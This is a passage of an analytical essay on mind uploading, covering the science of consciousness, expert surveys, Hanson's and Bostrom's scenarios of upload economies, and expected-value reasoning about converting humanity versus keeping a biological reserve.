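| Which areas become synchronised | Areas that recognise types of object, with the prefrontal cortex | Areas within the back of the brain, for as long as the experience lasts | Some synchrony between frontal and early visual areas; no lasting synchrony within the back |

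In the recordings from inside the skull, a computer using electrodes at the back of the brain could tell with more than 95 percent accuracy whether someone was looking at a face or an object, and it could do so for roughly as long as the picture lasted. Using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, it was about 70 percent accurate, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

Each theory therefore got some things right and failed on something important. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review by Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), notes that the consortium declined to name a winner. It argues that insensitive measurements can't explain the missing prefrontal burst, because the same prefrontal areas responded strongly when a picture appeared and other areas responded when it disappeared. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data.

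Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out the more general problem that competing theories often make the same predictions. Some theories on which consciousness involves the brain representing its own states also predict that information about the picture will be found in the prefrontal cortex. Lamme's theory, like Tononi's, predicts that the important activity will be at the back of the brain. An experiment that confirmed one of these predictions would be consistent with several theories, which could have completely different implications for whether computers can be conscious.

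Cogitate showed participants pictures they could see clearly. A paper described in AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* criticises common methods that make a picture hard to see, such as flashing another picture immediately afterwards. These methods can reduce the brain's ability to process the picture, so researchers may mistake weaker processing for a lack of consciousness. Cogitate's clear pictures avoid this problem, but they left the researchers with no unseen pictures for comparison. The results are therefore more useful for studying how the brain handles what people see than for studying what makes the difference between seeing and not seeing.

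*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the next round, which will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Tononi and Koch are again among the researchers. Experimenters can usually interfere with the brain more directly in animals than in people, but they have to infer what a mouse sees from its behaviour. The protocol was published in February 2026 and contains no results.

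### Why the results do not carry over to silicon

A clear winner in Cogitate's experiment still wouldn't have settled whether uploads are conscious. Ferrante and colleagues explain that they tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, because the mathematical or computational core of a theory is hard to test directly. If the workspace theory had lost, its supporters could have kept the idea of a workspace and moved it to another part of the brain. An emulation copies both the front and the back of the brain, so the upload will have a copy of whichever one matters. Whether the upload is conscious depends instead on the core question of whether the copied activity is enough by itself or the hardware also needs the right physical structure.

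Every participant also had a living brain, so the experiment can't show whether the same activity would be enough for consciousness in a computer. Scientists can extend a theory to cases they can't examine when the evidence favours it over its rivals, as physicists do when they apply laws tested on Earth to the inside of the sun. But rival theories of consciousness can predict the same results for every experiment on a healthy human and differ only about machines.

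The "unfolding argument", which Doerig and three colleagues published in 2019, shows how this can happen with integrated information theory. An engineer can take a network with feedback loops that runs for ten steps and lay out ten copies of it in a row, with each copy sending signals only to the next. The row produces the same output as the original but has no feedback, so its Φ is zero and, according to the theory, it is unconscious. A person's reports are outputs, so if someone replaced a brain with its unfolded version, every experiment that relied on reports would come out the same. Supporters of the theory can answer that nobody has an unfolded brain, and that reports are trustworthy in the brains people actually have. This is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a way to test the theory's claims about computers.

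Klatzmann and Doerig think experiments could support one kind of biological view, which holds that biology matters because living tissue processes information in some way that machines can't. Its defenders have to show that some feature exists only in living things and that consciousness comes and goes with it. So far they have shown at most one of these things for any given feature. Experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but no one has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Other features of biology may be extremely hard to build into a machine, but no one has shown that consciousness depends on them.

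Proof of both halves would count against uploading, but the failed copies would probably behave differently from the original people in ways that others could notice. It would still be hardest to tell whether an upload is conscious if it behaved exactly like the original person.

### What experts believe without a test

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The survey had 1,785 participants, though not all of them answered every question. About 54 percent accepted or leaned towards death, and about 27 percent towards survival. The question is about whether the person survives, so someone certain that the upload would be conscious could still answer "death" because they think it would be somebody else.

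Answers to the survey's question about teletransportation were less pessimistic than those about uploading. McKenzie and colleagues report that about 40 percent chose death and 35 percent survival. The teletransporter builds a new body out of ordinary matter, and few people would expect that body to be unconscious. The extra pessimism about uploading may therefore come partly from doubts about whether a computer can have experiences. This is weak evidence, because the two questions may have been answered by different people, and some of them may think that a person has to have a body.

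The same survey asked which kinds of things include some conscious members. About 39 percent of respondents included future AI systems, while about 3 percent included the AI systems of the time. That question is closer to the one about uploads, but it covers every kind of AI and doesn't mention copies of brains.

Scientists who study consciousness seem more open to the idea. Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 researchers at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the field's main association. About two-thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes" when asked whether machines could have consciousness, now or in the future. The 67 experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* gave a median probability of 90 percent that computers could have experiences in principle. Many of those experts work on digital minds, and people who think that digital minds are impossible are less likely to choose that career.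 The claim that some machine could be conscious is also weaker than the claim that an upload on an ordinary computer would be, and a supporter of integrated information theory can accept the first and reject the second.

McKenzie and colleagues asked most directly about emulation, but their sample was tiny. They invited 46 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people for possible revival, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. They asked respondents what they thought of being revived by whole brain emulation if it were done "optimally", with brain-like hardware if necessary. Respondents who weren't interested in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined a particular customer would.

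| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect revival with continuity of experience | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards that view | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean against it | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival or allow continuity of experience | 4 (18%) |

The question combines consciousness with survival, so a "no" could mean that the emulation would feel nothing or that it would be another person. It also allows for brain-like hardware, so a "yes" doesn't imply that an ordinary computer would be good enough. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that people in the field are likely to be optimistic, and some of them have a financial interest in it. On average, the respondents gave emulation a 62 percent chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved in 2025 or earlier, a higher chance than they gave the two methods that would repair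 or rebuild the body. But even in this group, five out of 22 at least leaned towards the view that the best possible emulation would not bring them back.

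## Whether free choice would lead biological humans to die out

Shiller wants people to decide together to let humanity die out, but biological humans could also die out without such a decision. This could happen if people uploaded one by one for their own reasons and too few of the rest had biological children. "Consensual extinction" is a name for the worst version of this, in which everyone freely chooses to upload and nobody notices that the uploads feel nothing.

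Competition could also lead biological humans to die out, but less peacefully. Uploads and biological humans might fight over land and energy, or a few biological humans might survive on the margins of a world full of unconscious uploads. Choice and competition would probably overlap, since people who couldn't earn a living in a biological body would have a strong reason to upload.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

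*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would not have her job, spouse or possessions, but it would already know contract law. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy could also borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until lawyers' pay has fallen to the lowest wage she would accept for a copy. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few who agree can supply the whole market unless somebody stops them.

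Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of one upload's hardware, plus its share of the training costs, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good uploads to compete for the job. As an invented example, suppose hardware costs $5,000 a year and training a lawyer costs $200,000. With 100,000 copies, each copy's share of the training is $2, so the wage would be only slightly above $5,000 a year, too little for a biological lawyer to live on.

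Uploads could also work faster. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a typical upload to run at about a thousand times human speed, so it could finish three years of work in a little over a day. He thinks the economy would double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, thinks even a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling is generous, because each speed-up would run into new bottlenecks such as zoning and scarce resources. He may well be right about growth, but wages could still fall even if the economy grew more slowly than Hanson expects.

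According to Hanson, most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people. An upload economy could therefore start without most people uploading, and an ordinary person who uploaded wouldn't get their job back. Their main gain would be a lower cost of living, because an upload needs no food and costs less to run at a slower speed. An article by the Future of Life Institute describes a world in which this makes uploading more practical and people who resist are marginalized.

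Hanson assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. This was easier to believe in 2016 than now that AI has advanced much further than brain emulation. If AI reaches human level first, uploads will have to compete with it too, but biological workers won't be any better off. Hanson's earlier growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, found that machines first raise human wages by making people more productive, and can later lower them by taking over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* draws a similar conclusion about AI workers. Technological progress might keep wages up for a while, but land and energy would eventually become the limiting factors, and human wages could well fall below what people need to survive.

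### What biological humans would live on

Hanson expects all biological humans to retire and live on their investments. They would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, but the total would grow so fast that they would still get richer. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he adds that uploads would crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. He recommends making sure that everyone has assets or insurance before wages collapse, since people who own nothing would then have no income.

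In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan objects to Hanson's description of these people as "marginalized". He writes that if foragers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, we would call them fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge. But that would be true only as long as everyone else respected their property.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argues in Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* that clever uploads should be able to take all the income of biological humans, who would then go extinct unless the uploads gave them welfare. Uploads might be able to do this legally, by outbidding people for land or persuading governments to change the tax rules.

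Hanson replies that we rarely kill or rob retired people, even though they no longer work. In his 1994 article he asks why short people don't revolt tonight and kill all the tall ones, and answers that they have tall friends and know another group might be next. He thinks uploads would have similar reasons for restraint if they shared banks, courts and friendships with biological humans. Some uploads would also be retired and living on savings, so they would have a reason to defend property rights.

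Caplan answers that if each generation of uploads has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and uploads live through millennia in one calendar year, the chance of a seizure is about 40 percent a year. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. If uploads ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 30 years, there would be about 33 generations a year, and the yearly risk would be 15 percent. The risk over ten years would still be about 81 percent.

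The calculation treats each generation as an independent risk. The total risk would be lower if laws protecting property became harder to overturn the longer they lasted. But in another Econlib post (2016), Caplan predicts that uploads would soon develop a separate identity and that the risk of conflict would grow, especially since humans would no longer contribute anything to the economy. Nobody has a good way to estimate these chances, but the uploads' speed clearly makes the problem worse, because a pension system that lasted a human lifetime would have to survive about 80,000 years of upload politics.

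Hanson says he offers only "a reasonable hope". He expects the era he describes to last a year or two by the human calendar, and says he can't predict much after that. Caplan also complains that Hanson barely discusses biological humans, including how many children they would have. Hanson replies that very little happens to them during the era. This may be a fair description of a year or two, but it doesn't show whether there would be any biological humans a century later.

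### How competition could remove consciousness from uploads

Even if uploads are conscious at first, competition might make them lose consciousness. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which uploads gradually hand over their mental functions to more efficient modules.

The scenario begins with people who upload and make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can connect to more other parts, so they earn more. An upload that can rent an excellent arithmetic module has little reason to know arithmetic. Next it hires a language module to express its thoughts and an executive module to manage its life. Some uploads prefer to do all this themselves, but they are less efficient, and the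 others gradually outcompete them.

The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it who could benefit. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon, so he wouldn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such, but he would if the machines that won the competition felt nothing.

Even a small advantage in growth could be enough for uploads that outsource everything to become the majority. If one upload in a thousand did so, and these uploads multiplied 1 percent faster each week than the rest, they would outnumber the others by 21 to 1 after a thousand weeks, or about 19 years.

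Bostrom points out that conscious uploads could run out of resources and die out, or survive as an ever smaller share of the population. He thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because the unconscious majority would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Bostrom doubts that humour, music and other things people enjoy would survive among uploads just because they are useful for showing off, as a peacock's tail is. Uploads don't need to attract a mate to reproduce, and they could hire an auditor to inspect their minds, which would prove their abilities using fewer resources than a dance would.

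He also doubts that a free market would protect consciousness. The more efficient agents might steal from the others or get the laws changed in their favour. Conscious uploads might change their preferences over time, or make copies with different preferences. Even if everyone wanted conscious beings to exist in the distant future, each might leave others to pay for it, since one person's contribution would hardly affect the result.

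A government could use taxes or bans to make outsourcing less profitable. But Bostrom argues that this would fail if only one country did it, because that country would grow more slowly than its rivals. They would eventually overtake it, or it would drop the policy to avoid being overtaken. Evolution would then select between countries instead of between individual uploads. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. He admits that it could also turn into a permanent global tyranny.

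Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to be confident that competition won't favour unconscious systems. Consciousness might be useful, for example if global workspace theory is right and an efficient mind needs a workspace. But specialised modules might have a better way to share information than a brain does, so this isn't much reassurance.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has a similar worry. He expects employers to have uploads "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argues that workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex help people form relationships, so competition would be more likely to adapt these traits than to discard them. In *The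 Age of Em*, he adds that minds are too complicated to redesign easily, so uploads might lose some interest in art or parenting but would probably keep all the major human abilities.

This is a good reply to Alexander, but it does little to answer Bostrom. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era ends once people know enough about the brain to split off parts of minds, which is just when Bostrom's outsourcing begins. Hanson also says he isn't offering long-term assurances. Both could be right if uploads stay recognisably human for a year or two by our calendar and are then free to take themselves apart.

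A post on the blog Bayesian Investor about how uploads evolve replies more directly to Bostrom. It argues that the danger depends on how consciousness, or whatever else people value, would disappear. If a single identifiable step removed it, most people would have a good reason not to take that step. It would be harder to resist repeatedly giving up a millionth of what one cares about in exchange for twice as much of the rest. But societies might not need to prevent every case. They tolerate some crime, and could perhaps allow unconscious uploads to reach 1 or 2 percent of the population before suppressing them. A slightly more efficient version of an existing upload would spread slowly enough for the others to react.

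This plan requires someone to count the unconscious uploads, and as the previous section explained, nobody knows how to do that. A government could count uploads with unusual designs instead, but it wouldn't know which designs mattered. The author also accepts that if consciousness disappears when people first upload, unconscious uploads would multiply too fast for a policy of waiting until they reached 1 percent to work. The author sees little urgency because he or she expects the first uploads to be conscious, but someone who gives Searle's view a 20 percent chance should see more.

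### Why refusing could become harder

Each person who uploads could make life slightly worse for those who don't. The upload and its copies would compete with them for jobs, and doctors and shops that serve people with bodies would lose a customer. Friendships would suffer too. If uploads ran a thousand times faster than biological humans, an upload that slowed down to talk with a biological friend for an hour would miss about six weeks with its colleagues, and might visit less often over time.

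Free choice could lead to an outcome that hardly anyone wants. For example, ten friends might all rather stay together, while nine of them would prefer that nobody uploaded. The tenth uploads anyway. A second friend will follow once one has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who will follow once nine have gone. All ten therefore upload. But if the friend who would have followed three others waits for a fourth, the process stops after three. A small difference in how stubborn people are can decide whether almost everyone uploads or only a few do.

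Doubts about consciousness could make people resist uploading more stubbornly, but those doubts may fade. Chalmers predicts that partial uploading will convince most people, because few will seriously think that a friend or relative who behaves normally has no experience. Once partial uploads are common, he says, doubting that they are conscious will seem like doubting that people of another ethnicity or gender are conscious. He still admits that it is logically possible for the process to turn everyone into beings without experience.

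This is plausible as a prediction about psychology. The comparison with prejudice also suggests that doubters would learn to keep quiet, because it would be cruel to tell a grieving family that their mother's upload might feel nothing. But an upload's normal behaviour is almost no evidence of whether it is conscious, so people could become much more confident without learning anything new.

Copying could change majority opinion even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose half of a thousand people think uploads are conscious, and all 500 of them upload and end up as ten copies each. There would then be 5,000 believers and 500 doubters, so the share of the population that believes uploads are conscious would rise from 50 to 91 percent.

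Chalmers's prediction depends on partial uploads coming first. If destructive uploading arrives before them, families will hold a funeral for a relative and then hear a voice from a computer, with no gradual change in between. Many would probably find that harder to accept than an implant, though they might get used to it if uploading were useful enough. The Bayesian Investor post says that people who fear cameras will steal their souls tend to lose interest in their souls once cameras become useful to them, and takes this inconsistency as evidence that the worry wasn't very important to them. That inconsistency may only show that people find it hard to keep acting on an abstract fear. Cameras don't steal souls, but the fact that they are useful isn't evidence of that.

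### What people think of uploading now

In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) asked 1,007 online participants to read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements about his decision, such as whether it was morally correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher scores meant more approval.

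| Belief about life after death | Participants | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is some form of it | 340 | 3.91 |

The average for the whole group works out at about 4.2, slightly above the middle of the scale. People who felt more strongly that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife, but the link was weak and accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in approval. It was strongest among people who were uncertain about an afterlife. In that group, people who felt their lives mattered little approved about as much as non-believers, while those who felt their lives mattered a lot were closer to believers.

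It's unclear why believers should disapprove. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that most people don't need glasses but don't condemn those who wear them. Believers may see the scientist's act as a kind of suicide, or as interfering with a decision that belongs to God. In an earlier study from 2018 that used the same story, Laakasuo and others accounted for participants' attitudes to suicide and still found effects of disgust and familiarity with science fiction.

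That study and a later one from 2021 also give some idea of who approves most. Approval was higher among people who feared death, read or watched a lot of science fiction, or scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. It was lower among people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared strongly about moral purity. Religious people also approved less in an American sample, but not in a Finnish one.

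These results are a poor guide to how many people would upload. Participants judged somebody else's decision, and people can approve of a choice they wouldn't make themselves. The scientist in the story also wakes up, which removes the doubt about consciousness that might put people off. About two-thirds of the sample called themselves atheists or agnostics, and all were native English speakers. The 2023 analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance.

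If approval does predict who volunteers, its link with Machiavellianism could matter in Hanson's economy, where copies of a few early volunteers do most of the work. Biological humans would have more to fear if those volunteers were unusually manipulative. Hanson expects competition to favour agreeable and conscientious people, but a skilled manipulator can seem agreeable.

### Whether a refusing minority would last

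Biological humans would die out by choice only if nearly everyone agreed to it, which rarely happens. More than half of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and many religious people would have their own reasons to refuse. Some of these people might give in later, but a few thousand committed families would be enough to keep the species going.

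Whether biological humans died out would depend on when people uploaded. Someone who had three children and uploaded at 80 would leave the next generation as large as if they had died at that age. Uploading would reduce the biological population only if people did it before having children, or if they chose not to have any because they expected to live for a very long time.

Suppose that each woman has f children who grow up, and that a fraction u of each generation uploads before having any. The biological population then stays the same size if

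u = 1 − 2/f.

A community whose women have three children on average can lose a third of its young people in every generation without shrinking. At 1.5 children per woman, it shrinks by a quarter per generation even if nobody uploads. Bostrom and Hanson both mention the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose women had nine children on average. At that rate, a community could lose 78 percent of each generation and stay the same size. If 10,000 people had families of that size and nobody left, they would have more than 80 million descendants after six generations.

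In some samples, religious people disapprove of uploading more than non-religious people do, and Bostrom cites research in which non-religious people had fewer children than average. The people most likely to refuse uploading may therefore also have the most children. If so, free choice would make full conversion less likely over time, because each generation of biological humans would mostly be the children of people who had refused.

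The greater danger is that the minority would lose the means to live. It would need farmland and clean water for centuries, while uploads could double in number within days and would want the same land for power stations and computers. Six human generations would take about 150 years, which a typical upload in Hanson's economy would experience as 150,000 years, and no human system of property rights has lasted nearly that long. If uploads came to regard the refusers' doubts as prejudice, they might see little point in reserving so much land for people who could, in their view, just upload.

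Free choice alone would therefore probably leave a small biological population. That population might well die out later, but the cause would more likely be uploads taking its land or income than free choice.

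## What a mistake would cost in either direction

If people have to decide about uploading before anyone can tell whether uploads are conscious, they could make one of two mistakes. Everyone could upload when the uploads are not conscious (a mistaken conversion), or people could decline to upload when the uploads would have been conscious (a mistaken restraint).

*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes a similar dilemma about AI in general. Wrongly assuming that a machine feels nothing could cause suffering on an industrial scale, while wrongly assuming that it has feelings wastes resources that could have helped someone who does. Because the first mistake seems worse, much of the work on AI welfare recommends treating machines as conscious when in doubt, at least where this takes few resources. With full conversion, though, the dangerous mistake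 is to assume that the machines are conscious when they aren't, because people would be relying on them to continue human experience.

A society could guard against both mistakes at once by protecting uploads from harm in case they are conscious and ensuring that some biological humans remain in case they aren't.

### What each mistake would cost

If uploads are not conscious, replacing humanity with them would kill everyone who uploaded destructively and prevent all the biological lives that would have followed. In Scientific American, Baum considers a lack of consciousness the biggest risk of uploading. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might not mind, since a world without experience contains no pain, but few people would agree.

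If holding back from uploading is a mistake, the most obvious harm is the deaths of people whom uploading could have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. His paper is about when to build superintelligent AI, and he deliberately leaves out digital minds, but one of his comparisons also fits uploading. He argues that taking a large risk with a new technology is more like a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation than like playing Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades.

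Restraint could also prevent a huge number of good lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. With 10 billion biological humans around each of its roughly 10¹³ stars, it could hold 10²³ people. Computers powered by the same stars could run about 10³⁸ human lives in a century, and he takes it for granted that these simulated people would have experiences. In a footnote about artificial successors, Shiller similarly argues that the advantages of a lasting utopia would build up with every generation, so never creating one would mean losing far more than the benefit to the first generation.

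But most of these benefits don't require everyone to upload. If uploads are conscious, a society could save many dying people by letting them upload, and could fill other galaxies with uploads, while some people continued to live and have children in the ordinary way. The deaths that uploading could prevent are therefore a strong argument against banning it, but a much weaker argument against keeping a biological population.

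A society that already had uploads could make a different mistake by treating them as objects. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) compares the case of Emma, an imaginary emulation, to putting people into comas in which they would probably be conscious and suffering. That would be wrong even if, by luck, they felt nothing. But a society can avoid this mistake by treating its existing uploads well, and it doesn't have to make more of them to do so.

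Slowing down research would also delay more ordinary benefits. Baum points out that the neuroscience and imaging technology that could lead to uploading also help treat patients, monitor pollution and find landmines. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the risks in the near term.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how the two mistakes compare. Suppose a future in which people stay biological is worth 1, a future of conscious uploads is worth k, and a future of unconscious uploads is worth 0. Let p be the probability that uploads are conscious.

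Converting everyone now has an expected value of p × k, so it beats staying biological forever if p × k is more than 1, as in Agar's wager. But a society could also find out the truth first. It would then convert if uploads were conscious and stay biological if they weren't, and the expected value would be

p × k + (1 − p) × 1.

| | p = 0.8, k = 5 | p = 0.5, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | 1 | 1 |
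| Convert now | 4 | 0.75 |
| Learn the truth first, if this costs nothing | 4.2 | 1.25 |
| Most that a delay can cost and still be worthwhile | Just under 5% | 20% |

In the first case, converting now would give the society a future worth 4, and learning the truth first would add only 0.2. A delay that reduced the future's value by 5 percent would cancel that gain, since 95 percent of 4.2 is slightly less than 4. In the second case, the society would stay biological if it had to choose now, which would give it a future worth 1. Learning the truth first would add 0.25, so a delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the future's value by less than 20 percent.

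These limits assume that delay reduces the value of both futures equally. If delay reduced only the value of the upload future, the limits would be 5 percent and 33 percent.

The result depends heavily on k, which could also be less than 1, or even negative if uploads were miserable. Baum warns that conscious uploads might have different, worse emotions than ours. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* disagreed about whether digital minds would have good or bad lives overall, but leaned slightly towards good.

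### How long it makes sense to wait

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. According to the OECD, a decision has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and people can learn more by waiting. The gains of 0.2 and 0.25 in the example are quasi-option values, and even someone who didn't mind taking risks would have a reason to wait for them.

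The outcome of full conversion is uncertain, and it would be hard to reverse. A society that holds back can still upload later, although this won't help people who die in the meantime. A fully converted society could perhaps grow new humans from stored cells, but only if the uploads saw a reason to.

It's less clear that people would learn anything by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", where the information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some facts about uploading wouldn't arrive that way, because nobody can check whether a copied person remembers their childhood until someone makes a copy. But making more copies wouldn't show whether they were conscious, since they would claim to be conscious either way. That knowledge would probably have to come from better theories and research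 on living brains, which can continue while people wait.

McClelland doubts that science will ever provide an answer. He thinks consciousness resists scientific investigation in a way that ordinary subjects don't, and that the underlying problem is "going nowhere fast". If he is right, a society that waited would suffer the harms of delay without getting the answer it was waiting for.

An imperfect test might not help much either. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not uploads are conscious. At p = 0.8 and k = 5, failing the test would lower the probability that uploads are conscious to about 31 percent. Converting would still be worth about 1.5, compared with 1 for staying biological, so a society that maximised expected value would convert everyone whatever the result. The test would have to be right more than 94 percent of the time before a failure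 could change the decision. At p = 0.5 and k = 1.5, however, the 90 percent test would help, raising the expected value from 1 to 1.175.

But research might also show how to fix the problem. If integrated information theory is true, engineers could run uploads on brain-like chips, and a future that would have been worth 0 might be worth 5. No chip would help, though, if consciousness requires living tissue. If waiting always led to conscious uploads, then at k = 5 and p = 0.8, a delay that reduced the future's value by up to 20 percent would be worth accepting.

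The length of delay equivalent to a 5 percent loss depends on whose lives count. About 62 million people die each year, a little under 1 percent of the world's population, so if only people now alive count, a delay of around six years would lose 5 percent of them. If all future people count equally and civilisation could last a billion years, 5 percent is 50 million years. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total happiness should care far more about safety than speed, because reducing the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares only about existing people has to balance that risk against the chance that they will die of old age while waiting.

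Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the second point of view and calculates how long to wait before launching superintelligent AI. The best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is short when safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it hardly progresses, because waiting achieves little. Moderately slow progress justifies the longest delays. The old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Haggstrom, who is 58, rejects the paper's conclusion in *Full speed ahead* and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

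In another version of the model, researchers can test the AI as they make it safer. The best plan is then to launch early if the AI keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this works only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. For uploading, McClelland's doubts suggest that progress would be slow or nonexistent, and a fixed date for reconsidering the question might pass without anyone having learned anything useful.

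### Keeping a biological reserve

A society could also convert almost everyone and leave a small share of its resources to biological humans. Suppose that p = 0.8 and k = 5, that this biological reserve gets 1 percent of all resources, and that each future's value is proportional to the resources it has. If uploads are conscious, the future is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96. If they aren't, only the reserve has any value. Let r be the share of the full biological future that its members eventually recover. The expected value is then

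0.8 × 4.96 + 0.2 × r ≈ 3.97 + 0.2r.

Full conversion is worth 4, so the reserve is better if r is more than about 0.16.

If the reserve never got more than its original 1 percent, r would be only 0.01, and the reserve wouldn't be worth the resources it takes up. A reserve of any size has to recover at least 16 times the share it started with. One that started with more than about 6 percent of resources could never meet this condition, because it would have to recover more than 100 percent. But recovery doesn't have to be certain. A one-in-five chance of getting everything back counts as r = 0.2, which is enough.

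Shiller would allow a token population of biological humans for the sake of variety. A few villages might be enough for that, but they would be poor insurance unless they could grow into a civilisation.

People would have to discover the mistake before they could recover anything from the uploads. Members of the reserve could go on studying consciousness, and even unconscious uploads could help, since a faithful copy of a neuroscientist would be as good at analysing data as the original. Some uploads might accept a finding that they weren't conscious, especially copies of people who had doubted that computers could be. But most would probably treat their apparent experiences as proof that the researchers were wrong.

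If the uploads did accept it, they would still have to hand back resources. They might keep a promise their originals had made, because a faithful copy of an honest person would behave honestly. They might also have enough to spare, since Hanson expects an upload economy to increase total wealth. But they might not have to fulfill the promise until thousands of years of upload time had passed, and uploads that broke it would have more resources to multiply. They also couldn't return any energy they had already used.

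It's therefore hard to be confident that r would be above 0.16 if the reserve depended on the uploads' goodwill. The odds would be better if the reserve's members had enough land and energy of their own to expand without asking the uploads to give anything back.

### Losing everything

Converting everyone after uploads have failed a 90 percent accurate test seems reckless, even though it has a higher expected value than staying biological. One explanation is that an expected value calculation gives equal weight to losses and gains of the same size. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even if winning also paid $10,000.

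He models this kind of caution with a standard formula in which the value of an outcome of size x is proportional to x^(1 − γ), and a higher γ means more caution. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics research, which makes a future five times as large only about 3.3 times as good.

At p = 0.8 and k = 5, converting now would still be better than staying biological, but a society this cautious could accept losing up to about 9 percent to a delay, compared with just under 5 percent before. Even this moderate caution makes a 1 percent reserve much easier to justify, because the society would be better off with one if r were more than about 0.03, instead of 0.16. After a failed test, converting would be worth 1.01 and staying biological 1, so the choice would hardly matter.

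People might reasonably object that the formula describes what individuals want for themselves. I may care less about my thousandth year than my fiftieth, but that doesn't mean the thousandth happy person matters less than the fiftieth. On the other hand, if a civilisation loses everything, nobody is left to try again.

With extreme caution, however, the formula can't help anyone choose. If γ is 1 or more, a future worth 0 is infinitely bad, and no value of k can justify even the smallest risk of it. But biological humans could also die out in a war or a pandemic, so every option carries some risk and would be infinitely bad. Levy found this problem in Agar's first version of the wager.

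Expected value also leaves out who takes the risk and whether they agreed to it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes this point about risks to emulations. Such risks need a justification even if expected value shouldn't settle every decision, and they are far greater than those we accept from airlines or drinks companies. The same is true of conversion. Nobody would let an airline run flights with a 20 percent chance of crashing just because the surviving passengers would benefit greatly. Adults who upload can at least consent to the risk, but the children they might have had can't.

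### Tiny chances of a vast future

In the example, k is 5 or less. Taken at face value, Bostrom's figures of 10³⁸ digital lives and 10²³ biological ones make k about 10¹⁵. Conversion would have a higher expected value than staying biological whenever p was above 10⁻¹⁵. Someone who gave uploads a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious would have to support converting everyone, despite being almost certain that this would end human experience. Philosophers call such reasoning fanatical, and it resembles Pascal's wager much more closely than Agar's argument does.

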